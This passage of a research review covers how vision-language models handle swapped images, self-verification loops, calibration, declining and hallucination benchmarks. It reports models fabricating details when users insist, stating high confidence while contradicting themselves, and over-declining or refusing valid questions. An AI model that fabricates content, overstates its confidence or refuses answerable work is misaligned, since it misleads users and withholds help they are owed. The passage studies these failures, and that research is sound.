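| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 19.9 | 88.8% → 34.1% | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 34.3 | 79.9% → 19.6% | 60.3 |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4% → 21.4% | 27.0 | 69.8% → 27.4% | 42.4 |

Every thinking variant lost more accuracy than its instruct counterpart. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the larger instruct variants lost slightly less than the smallest one, but the larger thinking variants lost considerably more than the smallest. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the largest thinking model scored 88.8 percent on the B images and 84.4 percent on the A images, or the reverse, but its accuracy fell by at least 50 points either way.

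The other three models are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two thinking models built from it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 19.3 points. OpenVLThinker lost only slightly more, 21.8 points, so training a model to reason at length doesn't always make it much more vulnerable. VL-Rethinker lost 29.3 points even though its training forces it to reconsider its answers, so that training evidently didn't teach it to look at the image again.

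The models made some use of the new image. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 675 of the 800 questions correctly for A, and after the swap it gave the correct answer for B on 228 of those, or 34 percent. The instruct variant did so on 444 of the 662 it had answered correctly for A, or 67 percent. Since A and B have different answers, most of these changes must have come from the new image. When the thinking model was wrong both before and after the swap, it repeated the same mistake in 72 of 80 cases.

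### Whether trusting the notes is a fault

After the swap, the program recomputes the whole context with B in place of A, as if B had been there from the start. The model then has one image and an earlier description that doesn't match it, which is the situation a second look is supposed to catch. This answers the objection that a model might reasonably rely on what it already wrote because images don't normally change in the middle of an answer.

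Some trust in the notes is still sensible. Suppose that the notes and a fresh reading of the picture are each right 85 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If the two disagree and one of them is right, each is equally likely to be the right one. A careful reader would have no reason to favour either, and would look at the disputed detail again or report the conflict. Models may have a further reason to rely on text. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) split multimodal problems into sub-questions and found that models did about 20 percent worse on those that required visual reasoning than on those that required only text.

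A control experiment by Shi and colleagues makes this defence hard to maintain. They replaced A with an unrelated image from another subject, so the model's notes were no longer reliable, and counted how often the model explicitly noticed the change and refused or revised its answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking did so in only 35.6 percent of cases, compared with 70.4 percent for the instruct variant.

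A second look of this kind is also far from the severe test Popper and Mayo asked for, because the model usually keeps its old answer whether or not that answer fits the picture.

### Errors planted beside an unchanged video

Altering the model's written reasoning instead of the image avoids the objection about swapped images. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 short videos to five open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and planted one false detail in the written reasoning about each video. They chose details to which the model itself assigned a high probability, then let it continue reasoning.

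The false detail corrupted the later reasoning in 50 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of error. The models used the video to explicitly reject it in at most 7 percent of cases. The researchers call this adherence to earlier text "textual inertia".

The main finding, that models correct themselves in less than 10 percent of cases, counts only explicit rejections of the false detail. In another 7 to 49 percent, the model reached an answer consistent with the video and never mentioned the false detail. Some of those may be silent corrections, since a model can check a detail without writing that it did. In others, the detail may not have mattered to the answer. For example, when the error concerned an object in the first step, Keye-1.5-8B's reasoning was corrupted 92 percent of the time, yet half its answers were right.

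### Longer notes and stronger inertia

Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the original reasoning they kept before the swap. On MathVerse, the geometry part of the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored as follows:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| None | 96.5% |
| 25% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 39.0% |
| 75% | 27.0% |
| All | 22.5% |

This could explain much of the gap between the two variants, because thinking models write more. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the thinking model scored 67.5 percent with a quarter of its notes, while the instruct variant scored 61.3 percent with all of its notes. But a longer extract also contains more statements about the old picture, and eventually the old answer. Padding the notes with text that makes no claims about the image would show whether length matters on its own.

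Thinking models correct themselves less in some settings, but not in all. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked 18 VLMs as they reasoned and found that they tended to reinforce their early answers, although models trained to reason corrected themselves more than instruct models did. When the study added misleading hints to the text, the reasoning-trained models mentioned them more often, but their long, fluent explanations could still appear to rest on the image when the answer came from the hint.

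### When the user asks

The same models use the new picture much better when the user asks them to look again. Shi and colleagues ended the model's first response and added a user message, "Check the image again and re-examine", with picture B in place as before.

| Model | No swap | Own announcement | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
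| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The largest thinking model could therefore read B despite long, misleading notes. With unrelated images, the user's request raised its detection rate from 35.6 to 98.3 percent.

Further variations suggest that the recovery needs both a new turn and a meaningful request. Inserting only the markers that open and close a user's turn, with no message, gave this model 37.9 percent. Adding a strange but meaningful warning to the model's own reasoning, saying that an "image hash mismatch" required inspection, gave 47.8 percent. A random string of characters made all four models break down completely.

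A user's request to look again may work partly because people seldom ask for a second look at an answer they accept, so the request is evidence of a mistake. A model's own "wait" is much weaker evidence, because thinking models write such words in 93 to 97 percent of their answers. The study didn't measure how often a user's request makes a model abandon a correct answer when the image has stayed the same, so it doesn't show whether the request only improves the model's judgement or also makes it doubt correct answers.

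### Attention before and after the announcement

To explain the difference, Shi and colleagues measured how much attention the models paid to the image. For an output position t in one layer, their score is

S(t) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(t, v),

where H is the number of attention heads in the layer, v runs over the image tokens, and Aₕ(t, v) is the weight that head h gives to token v. They averaged the score over the 100 tokens before the prompt to look again and the 100 after it, in 100 cases. The values are apparently percentages of all attention.

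| Thinking model, layer | Own announcement | User's request |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, layer 21 | 2.54 → 4.98 | 1.80 → 6.49 |
| 235B, layer 55 | 1.35 → 2.41 | 0.65 → 2.85 |
| 235B, layer 57 | 0.81 → 1.20 | 0.50 → 1.21 |

The paper emphasises that attention rose about twice as much after a user's request as after the model's own announcement, but the announcement still raised attention by 79 percent in layer 55. Part of the difference arises because attention started lower in the user condition. The paper does not explain this, although the earlier text was supposed to be the same in both conditions. In layer 57, attention ended at almost the same level in both conditions, while accuracy was 34.1 percent in one and 85.4 percent in the other.

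Even a cleaner attention pattern would not prove that a model had examined the image properly. Attention weight measures how much a position draws from the image tokens, but its effect also depends on what those tokens contain and how later layers use that information. VLMs attend to the image about as much when they invent objects as when they name real ones. In three of the four layers measured in this experiment, the 8B thinking model attended to the image slightly more after its announcement than the 8B instruct model did, but it still got fewer answers right.

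In a stronger test, Shi and colleagues changed the attention directly, doubling the weights on image tokens in every layer and head while the model wrote its continuation. Accuracy rose from 36.6 to 54.8 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6 to 54.5 percent for the instruct variant. Too little attention to the image is therefore one cause of the failure, at least in these two models. The thinking model regained less than half of the accuracy it had lost, so other causes probably contribute. Increasing the weight on the image can also reduce the relative weight on the notes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

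### How artificial the test is

The experimenters chose when to insert the announcement, but a model might look more carefully when it decides for itself to recheck. They therefore repeated the test, swapping the image where the model's reasoning already contained a word such as "wait". They inserted the standard sentence only in answers without such a word. For the instruct models, they used a system prompt to encourage reflection.

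| Model | Inserted announcement | Natural reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 61.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 34.1% | 35.3% |

Natural reflections were no better, and for the instruct models they were clearly worse. The wording of the announcement also made little difference. Across ten versions, accuracy averaged 38.9 percent for the 8B thinking model and 36.5 percent for the 235B thinking model, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 4.9 points.

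The notes coherently describe a different picture, whereas a model's own mistakes are more often isolated misreadings, which might be easier or harder to catch. Models seldom explicitly corrected the errors planted in videos, which are more like these isolated misreadings.

No one has run the main test on a closed model, because it requires adding text inside the model's own response, which the companies' interfaces don't allow. Shi and colleagues could test only the effect of a user's request, on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 88.5 percent without an image swap and 86.1 percent after one. The new image arrived with the request, which was an obvious cue to use it, so the result doesn't show what Gemini does when the statement about looking again is in its own response.

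### MIRROR: marking a region and asking again

If announcing a check doesn't reliably make a model look at the image again, a program can force it to. In *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to run a loop called MIRROR. The model answers, names something in its answer that needs checking, and requests a mark on the image. A separate model, Molmo-7B, finds the place to mark, and the program draws a point or an outline there. The model then receives the marked image and revises its answer, repeating the loop until it requests no more marks. The model therefore encodes a changed image on each pass, but marking a region adds no detail to it, unlike cropping or zooming, which a later section covers.

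The training set has about 24,000 examples, many of them dialogues in which a wrong answer improves step by step. The researchers kept such a dialogue only if its score rose at every turn and it ended with the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gains ranged from 1.7 points on a test of reading text in photographs to 13.4 on HallusionBench.

| Benchmark | Original model | With MIRROR |
|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (paired questions) | 68.7% | 82.0% |
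| POPE (object presence) | 86.5% | 94.4% |
| MM-Vet (mixed skills) | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 23.4% | 28.3% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.1% | 87.9% |

According to its abstract, MIRROR improves performance and reduces hallucinations by about 7.2 percent. That figure matches the average gain, in points, over all 12 benchmarks, most of which do not measure hallucination specifically.

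Tools and prompting helped little without training. On MM-Vet, the original model scored 57.9 percent with the marking tool and 57.1 percent with prompt examples of how to run the loop. Training on the same material, formatted as plain questions and answers, gave 61.0 percent, so part of the gain comes from the data. A trained version that could use the tool but not repeat the loop scored 62.7 percent, four points below the full system.

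MIRROR began a second round on 19.8 percent of MM-Vet questions. In those cases, it corrected a wrong answer 69.0 percent of the time and changed a right answer to a wrong one 3.5 percent of the time. For the untrained model with the prompted loop, the figures were 28.5 and 15.0 percent. Training evidently made the second round much more useful.

These counts may overstate the loop's benefit. They imply a net gain of about 13 points over the first answers, but the full system beat MIRROR's own one-pass version by only 6.8 points. MM-Vet gives partial credit, which could explain some of the difference. The training could also contribute, because it rewards the model for reproducing the whole dialogue, including the wrong first answer, and so may teach it to make some of the mistakes it later repairs.

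The average time per MM-Vet question rose from 2.81 to 3.73 seconds, and the output grew by 27 tokens. The system also needs the second model to place the marks. Zhang and colleagues report that the system still has trouble with abstract subjects and fine-grained combinations of attributes, which are hard to indicate with a point.

The answering model chooses what to mark, so it never rechecks a mistake it doesn't suspect. Molmo-7B's location errors can be independent of the answering model's, but it still searches for what the answering model names. The researchers also didn't test marks in random places. If random marks helped as much as correct ones, the benefit would come from asking the model again rather than from having it look at the right evidence.

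### Five questions to the same model

In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a method called MOTIVE, which needs no second model. After each answer, the VLM responds to five yes-or-no questions about it: whether it is correct, whether visible evidence supports it, whether the evidence it would require is in the image, whether it fits the whole scene, and whether it contains an error. The reliability score s is the probability of the response that supports the answer, averaged over the five questions. If s is at least 0.5, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, up to three answers in total.

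Training rewards correct final answers and teaches the model to score right answers high and wrong ones low. The table gives averages over five benchmarks. A decision is correct if the model accepts a right answer or rethinks a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, MOTIVE | Correct decisions, ordinary self-verification | Correct decisions, MOTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.1% | 63.1% | 68.9% | 77.5% |
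| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.5% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 70.1% | 78.5% |

More than a fifth of the decisions were still wrong, and it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better verification. The ablation includes a version trained only to answer correctly, but its published scores are identical to those of the untrained models on every benchmark, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had trained it. Using several prompts seems to help a little. InternVL3-2B averaged 63.0 percent with one randomly chosen prompt, 64.3 with three and 65.2 with five.

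MOTIVE averaged between 2.2 and 2.3 turns per question, slightly fewer than ordinary self-verification but more than twice as many as answering once, and it made five judgements on each answer. On ScienceQA, the 3B model averaged 2.14 turns with a limit of three, so it must have rejected its first answer on at least 57 percent of the questions. The original model answered 80 percent of the ScienceQA questions correctly, so many of the rejected answers were correct unless training made the first answers much worse or the paper counts turns differently.

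### Errors that the verifier shares

The same model answers and verifies in MOTIVE, so one misreading can affect both. *When to Rethink* gives a formula for how much averaging helps. If each of K judgements is right on average but has an error of variance at most σ², and the correlation between any two errors is at most ρ, the expected squared error of their average is at most

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

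With five independent judgements, the bound is 0.2σ². If the correlation is 0.8, the bound is 0.84σ², and adding prompts cannot reduce it below 0.8σ². The formula also assumes that no judgement is systematically wrong. If the encoder failed to record a chicken's third leg, all five prompts would support "two legs", and their agreement would make the wrong answer look more reliable.

The experiments before MOTIVE's training show how such errors can spread. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote its own verification questions, its accuracy on table tasks was 53.7 percent with one verification question and 51.4 percent with three, compared with 55 to 57 percent with fixed prompts. The researchers suggest that the verification questions inherit the uncertainty of the first answer. A judge from another model family improved accuracy, and larger judges generally helped more, but this requires running another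 model.

Hiding the earlier text during the second look is another way to make it more independent. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) had models report what an image showed before they received the accompanying text. When this separation was incomplete, five of the six models did worse and Kimi-K2.5 did better. The study presents its explanation as an intuition, not a proven cause, but the same design could be used to hide a model's first answer when it looks at the image again.

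Neither MIRROR nor MOTIVE has been tested with an image swap. An experimenter could let either system answer a question about image A, replace A with image B, and ask the system to verify its answer. A verifier that compares the answer with the image should reject the answer far more often after the swap than when A is still there.

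## Whether confidence reflects what was seen, and when models decline

MOTIVE accepts an answer when the model's average support for it reaches 0.5. A rule like this works only if the model's confidence depends on what the image shows. Confidence can also come from the language prior, the wording of the prompt or a tendency to use assertive wording.

### Three things called confidence

Internal confidence is the probability that the model gives its answer. Suppose a photograph is dim and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.55 and "green" 0.45. If the program always selects the most probable word, the user sees "yellow" and can't tell that the probabilities were close. Confidence in longer answers is harder to measure, because the probability is spread over many wordings of the same claim. Some companies also hide these probabilities, so Basavaraj and Chandel couldn't measure calibration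 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model generates its stated confidence, such as "90 percent", like any other text, so it need not match the model's internal probability. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) gives an example in which a VLM had to identify a building in Mongolia from four options. It chose the reference answer, the Ulaanbaatar Department Store, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. When asked whether any sign identified the building, it answered no, again with a confidence of 4 out of 5. Both answers can be true, since a building may be recognisable by its shape. But the user can't tell from the first rating whether the model recognised the building by its appearance or guessed.

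The tone of a model's prose is separate from both numbers. "The banana is yellow" sounds certain whether the internal probability was 0.55 or 0.99. Most of the models that Asadi and colleagues tested without images wrote descriptions that showed no sign of doubt.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an experimenter sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

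ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, acc(b) is the share that are right and conf(b) is their average confidence.

Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence for each of ten identifications and gets six right. All ten fall into one confidence group, so the calibration error is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3. Ten answers is a small sample, but a model that was right 90 percent of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one set of ten in 80.

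The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the six right answers contributes 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33.

| Confidence stated | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
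| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six right, 10% for the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Stating 60 percent every time gives perfect calibration but doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The confidences in the last row separate the two almost perfectly, although their calibration error is higher. The Brier score reflects both properties.

Neither measure shows that a model used the image. If 95 percent of the bananas in a test are yellow, a model that always answers "yellow" with 95 percent confidence, whatever the photograph shows, is perfectly calibrated on that test. On a set of blue bananas, it would still be 95 percent confident, but its accuracy would be zero.

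### Confidence when the evidence is poor

Basavaraj and Chandel measured the calibration of internal confidence on multiple-choice questions under difficult conditions, including blurred or cropped images and false documents. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for Qwen2-VL, 0.20 for the small LLaVA model, 0.21 for InternVL3 and 0.30 for LLaVA-1.6, the same as the imaginary model above. These figures pool all the conditions, so they don't show how much of the error comes from blur. ECE also doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident.

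Another part of the study gives better evidence about blur. The researchers tested two rules for choosing an answer, instead of withholding it, when a model answered differently with and without the document. One rule always chose the answer the model gave from the image without the document, and the other chose whichever answer had the higher internal confidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always using the answer given with the document.

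| Model | False document: keep image answer | False document: keep more confident | True document, heavy blur: keep image answer | True document, heavy blur: keep more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | +19 | +11 | −53 | −3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +30 | +20 | −47 | −3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +43 | +18 | −48 | −3 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | +44 | +22 | −51 | −9 |

When the image was heavily blurred, the confidence rule avoided nearly all the damage, so the models were usually less confident in what they read from a blurred image than in what they read from a true document. Their internal confidence therefore partly reflects the quality of the evidence. When the document was false and the image was clear, the same rule recovered only 42 to 67 percent of the possible gain, because the false document often made the models more confident than the image did.

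Confidence seems to respond less when the image is sharp but irrelevant. *Detect Before You Leap* tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored only 0.61 at distinguishing relevant images from irrelevant ones, where 0.5 is chance. A model with a strong prior can give the same unsupported answer every time. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.90, though on a different selection of test questions. The states therefore contained information about the mismatch that hardly affected how much the answers varied.

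### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Many visual tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that earlier benchmarks of image questions requiring outside knowledge treated declining as incorrect. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining earns none. Even a model with no image scores higher on average by guessing, because a random choice among five options earns an average of 0.2 points.

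*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that language models keep guessing partly because the main benchmarks reward guessing. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers creates the same incentive.

Subtracting a penalty λ for each wrong answer changes the best policy. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering now scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

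| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if p is above | Average score for answering at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence and the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer. The decision will be good only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that states 90 percent confidence in each of ten identifications would answer all ten, because its expected score on each would be 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points. If only six were right, it would score 6 − 12 = −6, and declining every question would have been better.

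### Declining when the supplied evidence is misleading

Moratelli and colleagues built a benchmark that counts wrong answers and refusals separately. Its 2,775 questions, most about images, come with text or pictures, which may contain the answer, misleading material, or both. The researchers told models to rely only on this material and recommended declining when unsure. The table shows results for four commercial models from 2025 and two open ones when the material contained the answer and nothing misleading. The last column instead shows how often each model declined when all the material was misleading.

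| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Declined, misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 60.5 | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 13.9% | 45.9 | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 9.2% | 39.9 | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5% | 42.6% | 9.9% | 37.6 | 87.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 10.3% | 32.3 | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 33.9% | 27.1 | 13.7% |

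Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranks second by accuracy alone but last when each error carries a one-point penalty. The selection of questions may exaggerate its tendency to answer, because the researchers kept only questions that Qwen and three other open models had all answered incorrectly, rather than declined, without the supplied material.

Stricter instructions made models decline more often, but not always more selectively. The next table compares how models behaved when given no instruction about declining and when told to refuse unless the material fully supported the answer.

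| Model | Right, mixed material | Declined, mixed material | Declined, misleading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-16B | 57.9% → 50.9% | 1.0% → 21.4% | 5.7% → 62.3% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | 58.7% → 36.2% | 4.7% → 42.9% | 21.0% → 77.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 57.7% → 9.2% | 16.9% → 89.9% | 57.6% → 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.7% → 32.0% | 52.0% → 62.3% | 87.5% → 92.2% |

Ovis2 became much better at declining when it should, but its accuracy fell by seven points. Mistral declined nearly everything, so its refusals were a poor indicator of whether the answer was available.

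How often Keye declined also depended on whether the misleading material was text or pictures. When a picture supplied the answer and the misleading material was text, Keye declined 82.8 percent of the time and was right 0.9 percent of the time. When the misleading material was pictures, it declined 19.2 percent of the time and gave a wrong answer 71.4 percent of the time. Moratelli and colleagues conclude that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. But Keye mostly declined instead of repeating the text, so it may have declined because it couldn't resolve the conflict.

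### Prompts that demand an answer

A model that declines a neutral question may still answer when the user insists. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* using Ghost-100, a set of 800 generated images in eight categories. The images show name badges with blurred, meaningless or missing text, clocks with no readable time, and scenes that lack an expected object, such as a speaker with no microphone. Nine open models answered five increasingly forceful prompts about each image. For a badge, the first prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the last demands the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

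Fabrication usually increased as the prompts became more forceful. From the first level to the fifth, the rate rose from 21 to 38 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 23 to 42 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 39 to 64 percent for DeepSeek-VL-7B. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14 and 15 percent. Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5 percent to 13.5 percent at the third level, then fell to 0.1 percent at the fifth. The most forceful prompt may have triggered refusals unrelated to the image. In one published example, a model declined to give an unreadable name, citing privacy.

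The prompts in Jiang and colleagues' study vary the task as well as the tone, which they describe as the only variable. The first badge prompt needs only a yes or no, while the others ask for a name. For absent objects, the fourth prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and the fifth tells it to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that wrongly answers "present" at those levels may therefore be following instructions. The study's averages are also inconsistent. DeepSeek-VL-7B's is 61.8 percent in the text and 52.2 percent in the table, so changes within a model are safer to interpret than the ranking.

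The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rate each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a false claim with several invented details). Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rose from 2.39 to 2.85 across the five levels. The ratings measure tone and detail, but the average includes refusals, so it rises when fabrication becomes more common, even if each fabrication is no more elaborate.

In the published examples, stated confidence did not indicate when an answer was unreliable. Asked about the missing microphone, one model answered "absent" twice, "present" twice and then "absent" again, and stated a confidence of 95 each time. Another response gave both "present" and "absent" for a pair of earbuds, with a confidence of 100. These are selected cases, but they show that a model can reverse its claim without changing its stated confidence.

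### Checking the image before releasing an answer

An external program can decide whether to release an answer without relying on the model's confidence. *Detect Before You Leap* proposes a detector that first rejects blank images by their pixel statistics, such as how little the brightness varies. For other images, it uses an unmodified CLIP encoder to convert the question into a vector and compares this vector with every image patch at each of 32 layers. At each layer, it averages the similarity of the ten closest patches. When the image suits the question, this average tends to rise in the later layers. The detector then computes

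score = 0.50f + 0.25l + 0.15g + 0.10s,

where f is the overall similarity of the image and question, l is the average patch similarity in the later layers, g is the increase from the early layers to the later ones, and s is the slope across all layers. If the score is too low, the program refuses before the VLM runs.

The test had equal numbers of correct images, wrong images from the same domain, wrong images from another domain and blank images. The detector let through 10 percent of the invalid images, or 7.5 percent of all requests. Its overall accuracy of 83.5 percent implies that it also refused about a third of the valid questions.

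In a fuller version, the VLM classifies the image as related, unrelated or blank before answering, and a trained classifier combines this judgement with the CLIP measurements. The table compares this version with the VLM's judgement alone. The error rates are calculated from the published accuracies and counts, and the refusal figures in the third column are upper limits.

| Model | Invalid accepted, VLM alone | Valid refused, VLM alone | Invalid accepted, full detector | Valid refused, full detector |
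|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | about 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13% | about 6% | 9% | 19% |
| Kimi-K3 | 16% | about 2% | 9% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | about 2% | 9% | 27% |

The detector let fewer invalid images through, but for these models it refused several times as many valid questions. Three quarters of the test images were invalid, which makes this tradeoff look better than it would in most applications. If ten in 1,000 requests had an invalid image, adding the detector to GPT-5.4 would block one or two more of those ten and refuse roughly 250 more valid questions. The model would have answered some of those valid questions wrongly anyway. A developer could also choose a more lenient threshold, as with models retrained to decline.

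The detector measures whether an image suits a question, not whether the answer is right. On ReXVQA, its CLIP score was no better than chance at distinguishing the correct chest X-ray from another patient's. The full detector, trained without ReXVQA examples, let through about a third of the invalid inputs in that domain. It adds only 6.5 percent to processing time, so its main drawback is that it withholds some valid answers.

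A filter can also check the model's answer after it is written. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared answers about 2,671 document images with answers about damaged versions of the same images. All the models invented missing content, more often for numbers than for words. Filtering the answers with a language model reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36 percent on average and by up to 88 percent. That reduction has to be weighed against the valid answers the filter blocks, since blocking every answer would also eliminate exposure.

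### Comparing the answer with one given without the image

Another check runs the model twice, once with the image and once without, and withholds the answer if both runs agree. This would catch the imaginary model that answers "yellow" for every banana, but not an answer based on another patient's X-ray, because the wrong image could also change the answer.

The rule also withholds correct answers that match the model's expectation. In an example from *To See or To Please* (2026), Llama-3.2-11B correctly reported no skis in a photograph and gave the same answer without the photograph. When the researchers substituted a conflicting image, the model again reported no skis but mentioned a bicycle, so it was using the image. The study still classifies the case as a language shortcut.

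Such matches are common with yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96 percent on POPE with the image and 50 percent without it, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 46 percent of the questions. Withholding every matching answer would therefore discard at least 48 percent of its correct answers.

Comparing an answer's probability with and without the image would discard fewer usable answers than comparing only the wording. If "no skis" has a probability of 0.60 without the photograph and 0.99 with it, the image has raised the odds from 1.5 to 99, and the program could release the answer even though the words are the same. If the probability stays at 0.60, the image has added nothing, and the program could withhold the answer. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, and a large increase still doesn't prove that the right part of the image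 caused it.

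## Whether training on visual evidence reduces misidentification

A filter can withhold false claims after a model produces them, but training might make the model produce fewer. The training on blank and wrong images described earlier taught models when to decline. Other methods keep the correct image and try to base the model's words more closely on it. Some train the model to locate objects, some train it to prefer accurate descriptions, and some reward reasoning that depends on the image.

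### Fewer errors or fewer statements

Many of these studies score free-form descriptions with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of objects that people marked in the image. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are not on the list. CHAIR_s is the share of captions that mention at least one object that is not on the list. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of listed objects that the caption mentions.

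A model can lower CHAIR_s just by writing shorter captions. If each mentioned object has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a caption with five objects contains at least one error 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and a caption with three objects does 27 percent of the time, although CHAIR_i is 10 percent in both cases. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a method called VTI lowered CHAIR_s from 53 to 36 percent while making captions 18 percent shorter, but its CHAIR_i was no better than the unmodified model's.

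*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that invented objects become more common towards the end of a caption, so shorter captions can also lower CHAIR_i. A fair comparison therefore needs recall as well as an error rate.

### Training models to locate objects

Training a model to draw a box around every object it mentions should make it less likely to mention objects that aren't there. Several developers had reported that such training reduced hallucination. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) objected that the evidence came mainly from yes-or-no questions about MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that most VLMs had seen in training.

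The researchers trained models with and without two extra tasks. In the first, referring expressions, the model gives the box for a described region or describes the region in a given box. In the second, grounded captioning, it writes each object's coordinates into the caption as ordinary text, such as "[0.10, 0.05, 0.64, 1.00]". The basic training mix had about 590,000 examples, and the two tasks added up to 790,000 more. They used three language models and tried one of them with a second type of connector to the image encoder.

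The models did learn to locate objects. When trained on both tasks, the version built on the language model Vicuna placed an acceptable box for 74 percent of the descriptions in one test. The table shows how the models' short captions changed on 5,386 images from Objects365, which was not in their training data.

| Language model | CHAIR_i, basic training | CHAIR_i, both tasks added | Coverage, basic training | Coverage, both tasks added |
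|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 14.5% | 12.5% | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Phi-3 | 13.0% | 12.3% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| Vicuna | 12.4% | 12.6% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna, second connector | 15.8% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 25.9% |

Only Llama-3 improved noticeably, but its accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.0 percent on a second measure, which splits each caption into facts and has another model verify them. On MSCOCO, CHAIR_i changed by less than half a point for every model. Geigle and colleagues conclude that the extra tasks have little to no effect on object hallucination.

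Such training could appear to work on yes-or-no tests without improving the model's vision. After training on referring expressions, Llama-3's accuracy on one Objects365 test rose from 65.6 to 71.7 percent when the absent objects were ones that often appear with those in the picture, but fell from 83.1 to 76.1 percent when they were chosen at random. A greater tendency to answer "no" would produce both changes.

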